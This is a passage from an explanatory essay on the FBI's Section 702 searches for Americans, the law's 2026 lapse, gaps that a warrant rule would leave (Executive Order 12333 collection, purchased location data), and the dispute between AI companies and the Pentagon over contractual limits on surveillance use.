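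The FBI began tightening its system in 2021, and Congress put many of the changes into law in 2024. Agents must now actively choose to include Section 702 data in a search. Before searching for an American, they must write down the facts that justify it and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, except in an emergency. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists. Agents may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as threats to life. Both the FBI and the Justice Department audit every search for an American.

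The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives these totals, which match the oversight board's figures for 2023 and 2025:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | see below |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The latest yearly figures run from December to November, according to The Record. In its report for 2022, ODNI introduced a new way of counting that removed duplicates, which reduced that year's total from about 204,000 to 119,383. But the new method can't explain most of the longer decline, because the comparable figure for 2021 was nearly 3 million. About two-thirds of the 2021 searches came from one investigation into attempts to hack American infrastructure.

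Of the 7,413 searches in 2025, the FBI classed 3,934 as searches for subjects of its investigations and 786 as searches for possible victims. Unless those categories overlap, more than a third of the searches concerned Americans who were neither.

The steep fall in 2024 has at least two possible explanations. Agents may have stopped making unnecessary searches, or they may have avoided useful ones because the paperwork was tiresome and a mistake could damage their careers. The government mentioned the paperwork and the career risk to the oversight board's staff, who worried that agents might miss threats. The totals can't show which explanation matters more.

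The totals also leave out searches made with the "filtering" tools that the FBI used outside the normal rules, as the Brennan Center points out. An agent could call up a large set of results and then narrow them to one American, and the system would not count the second step. The uncounted searches could number anywhere from a handful to many thousands. The oversight board's staff thought the FBI's earlier filter had probably done little harm, because its results mostly overlapped with those of the original search. That overlap is good evidence against the charge that agents obtained extra messages, but it does little to answer the charge that they singled out an American without recording why.

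The same gap affects the compliance rate, because nobody audited the filtered searches. The Justice Department found that 98.5% of the FBI's recorded searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. If that rate held in 2025, about 110 of that year's recorded searches broke the rules, far fewer than before the reforms. The department's inspector general also concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be making widespread improper searches.

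The FBI made 839 "sensitive" searches in 2025, up from 227 in 2024. These are searches for people and organisations prominent in politics, the media or religion. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, a senator suggested that the administration might be using them against political enemies. The increase could also reflect more threats against public figures. For example, Iranian hackers had researched a former senior American official, and the FBI used Section 702 information to warn the person. The published counts don't separate searches that protect politicians from searches that investigate them, and a hostile government would learn very little if they did.

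Outside supervision has also weakened. President Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without the quorum it needs to adopt a report. Its staff and one remaining member, Beth Williams, therefore produced its 2026 review. The staff had access to classified material and their report is detailed, but no bipartisan board tested its conclusions.

### How Section 702 lapsed

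Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. On 17 March, the surveillance court approved another year of collection but found problems with the way agencies searched for Americans. The court's opinion remains secret. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the *New York Times* reported that the court barred the agencies from using filters to examine the communications of particular people in contact with foreigners. The administration appealed.

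Congress extended the law to the end of April and then for another 45 days. To get the second extension through the Senate, the leaders of its intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the court's opinion within 15 days, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office. Wyden told colleagues in June that the administration had refused. Senators and their cleared staff could read Wyden's classified account of the findings, but they couldn't discuss the details with voters.

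Democrats opposed extending Section 702 after Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

Collection continued because Congress had provided for this situation in the original 2008 law. Orders already in force remain valid until they expire, so companies must still hand over targets' messages, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the surveillance court held in a similar 2008 case that it could still make a company comply after an earlier law had expired. The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval runs until 17 March 2027.

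After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target under the stricter probable-cause test. That would better protect many foreigners, including people like the foreign minister's innocent secretary, but would end much of the collection.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections. Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act now. He expects a version passed in early 2027 to be "very different". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers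 Before New Congress*, reported that privacy advocates complained that Himes and Senator Mark Warner were defying the voters.

In a letter to Congress, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA warned that delay would endanger lives. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, where it would get little debate. Common Dreams reported their campaign in *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026). The groups have the better argument about timing, since collection can continue for about ten weeks after the new Congress meets. But those weeks could pass quickly, as they did in the spring, and the officials' warning would be much stronger in March.

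Negotiators from the two houses had not settled the matter by 18 November, and it was still unresolved on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### What a warrant rule would leave out

The warrant rule that Congress is debating would protect Ruth's messages from some searches because she is an American. It would give Marta no protection. An analyst could still search for her address without a warrant, even though both women wrote to the same supplier about the same pumps.

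An order that President Biden issued in October 2022 gives foreigners some protection. It requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, lists twelve legitimate objectives, and prohibits four others, such as suppressing dissent. It also sets broadly similar rules for keeping and sharing information about foreigners and about Americans. But a president can change these limits without Congress, and they don't require a judge to approve a search for Marta.

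A warrant rule for Section 702 would also leave out a great deal of collection abroad. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, is the main authority for American intelligence work that falls outside the surveillance statute. Section 702 applies if the NSA gets the supplier's email from an American provider, but the executive order usually applies if the agency copies the same email from a cable overseas. No court approves collection under the order in advance, and it can include bulk interception.

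Such a tap can also pick up Americans' messages, because their emails often cross foreign cables. Rules approved by the attorney general restrict searches for those messages. But if Congress required a warrant only for Section 702 data, an analyst without one might still be able to search for Ruth in the data from these taps. Requiring a warrant for both would protect her better, but the government's problem with early leads would then apply to both.

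Letting Section 702 expire has a similar weakness. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to replace the lost surveillance. Such an order would probably be challenged in court if it tried to compel American companies to cooperate, because the surveillance statute makes its procedures the only lawful ones for the activities it covers. The NSA could still collect more overseas, where it has fewer legal limits.

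The lapse even removed a protection for Americans, because the same part of the statute had required a court order to target an American abroad. Before 2008, the attorney general could approve such surveillance under the executive order without a court order. Critics who would rather let Section 702 expire than renew it without a warrant rule would need Congress to restore this requirement separately.

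Agencies can also buy information, such as the location data that phone apps and advertising companies collect and data brokers resell. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator said that FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data, and that immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can do the same. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Agencies argue that a purchase is different because nobody forces the broker to sell.

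This argument has some merit, since it would be odd if an advertiser or the Chinese government could buy a file that the FBI could not. But unlike an advertiser, the FBI can arrest people, and people who let a weather app use their location rarely expect the police to receive it. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The groups opposing the defence bill want Congress to close this gap too. Unless it does, an agent who needed a warrant to read Ruth's email to Istanbul could still buy a record of where she slept every night.

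### Limits set by AI companies

Language models make purchased data much more useful because they can combine millions of scattered records and pick out people who fit a description. Companies that supply the models can try to forbid this use in their contracts, even where the law allows it. An attempt to do so led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026.

The Pentagon already used Anthropic's models on classified networks and wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in a public statement that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government could buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could turn them into a detailed picture of anybody's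 life. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal. They also said that a private company should not decide how the military uses a product within the law. The two sides seemed to agree about the worst cases, but they differed over possibly legal practices that many people would call mass surveillance, such as buying a whole city's location records and having a model search them for protesters.

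On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it heard the case.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The terms it first published relied heavily on existing law, including the surveillance statute and Executive Order 12333. Critics pointed out that a promise to obey those laws leaves the Pentagon free to do whatever the laws allow. In early March, OpenAI announced stronger wording, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking people with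 purchased data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services under that contract without a further agreement.

The clause on purchased data is valuable because it goes beyond what the law clearly requires. The word "intentionally" makes the promise looser, because an agency that collects Ruth's email while targeting the supplier calls the collection incidental. A model that summarised her email for an analyst studying the supplier would therefore probably not break the promise. It is less clear whether the promise would be broken if the analyst then asked the model about Ruth herself, since the terms also refer to what existing law allows. Neither company's limits would protect Marta, because they cover only domestic surveillance.

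One argument for such limits is that Congress moves slowly. It has debated warrants for Section 702 for more than a decade, while language models have made it possible to screen millions of messages at low cost. Another is that a company may know better than its customer where its model makes mistakes. A third is that businesses refuse work for many reasons, so it would be strange if only AI companies had to sell their products for every legal purpose.

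The case against letting AI companies restrict how agencies use their models is that voters didn't elect the heads of these companies and can't remove them, as they can a government that spies on them. An executive who can forbid surveillance that Congress has authorised could also forbid a search that would stop an attack, or relax the rules in return for a larger contract. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company may be unable to see how an agency uses its model on a classified network, and the public can't see whether the company enforces its terms.

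Both objections are sound. The lack of democratic control is a reason for Congress to write the rules itself, but it does not justify making companies sell without conditions in the meantime. Contracts are hard to enforce, which is a reason not to rely on them for long. An agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can switch to another, as the Pentagon did, or download a model with open weights and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can cut it off.
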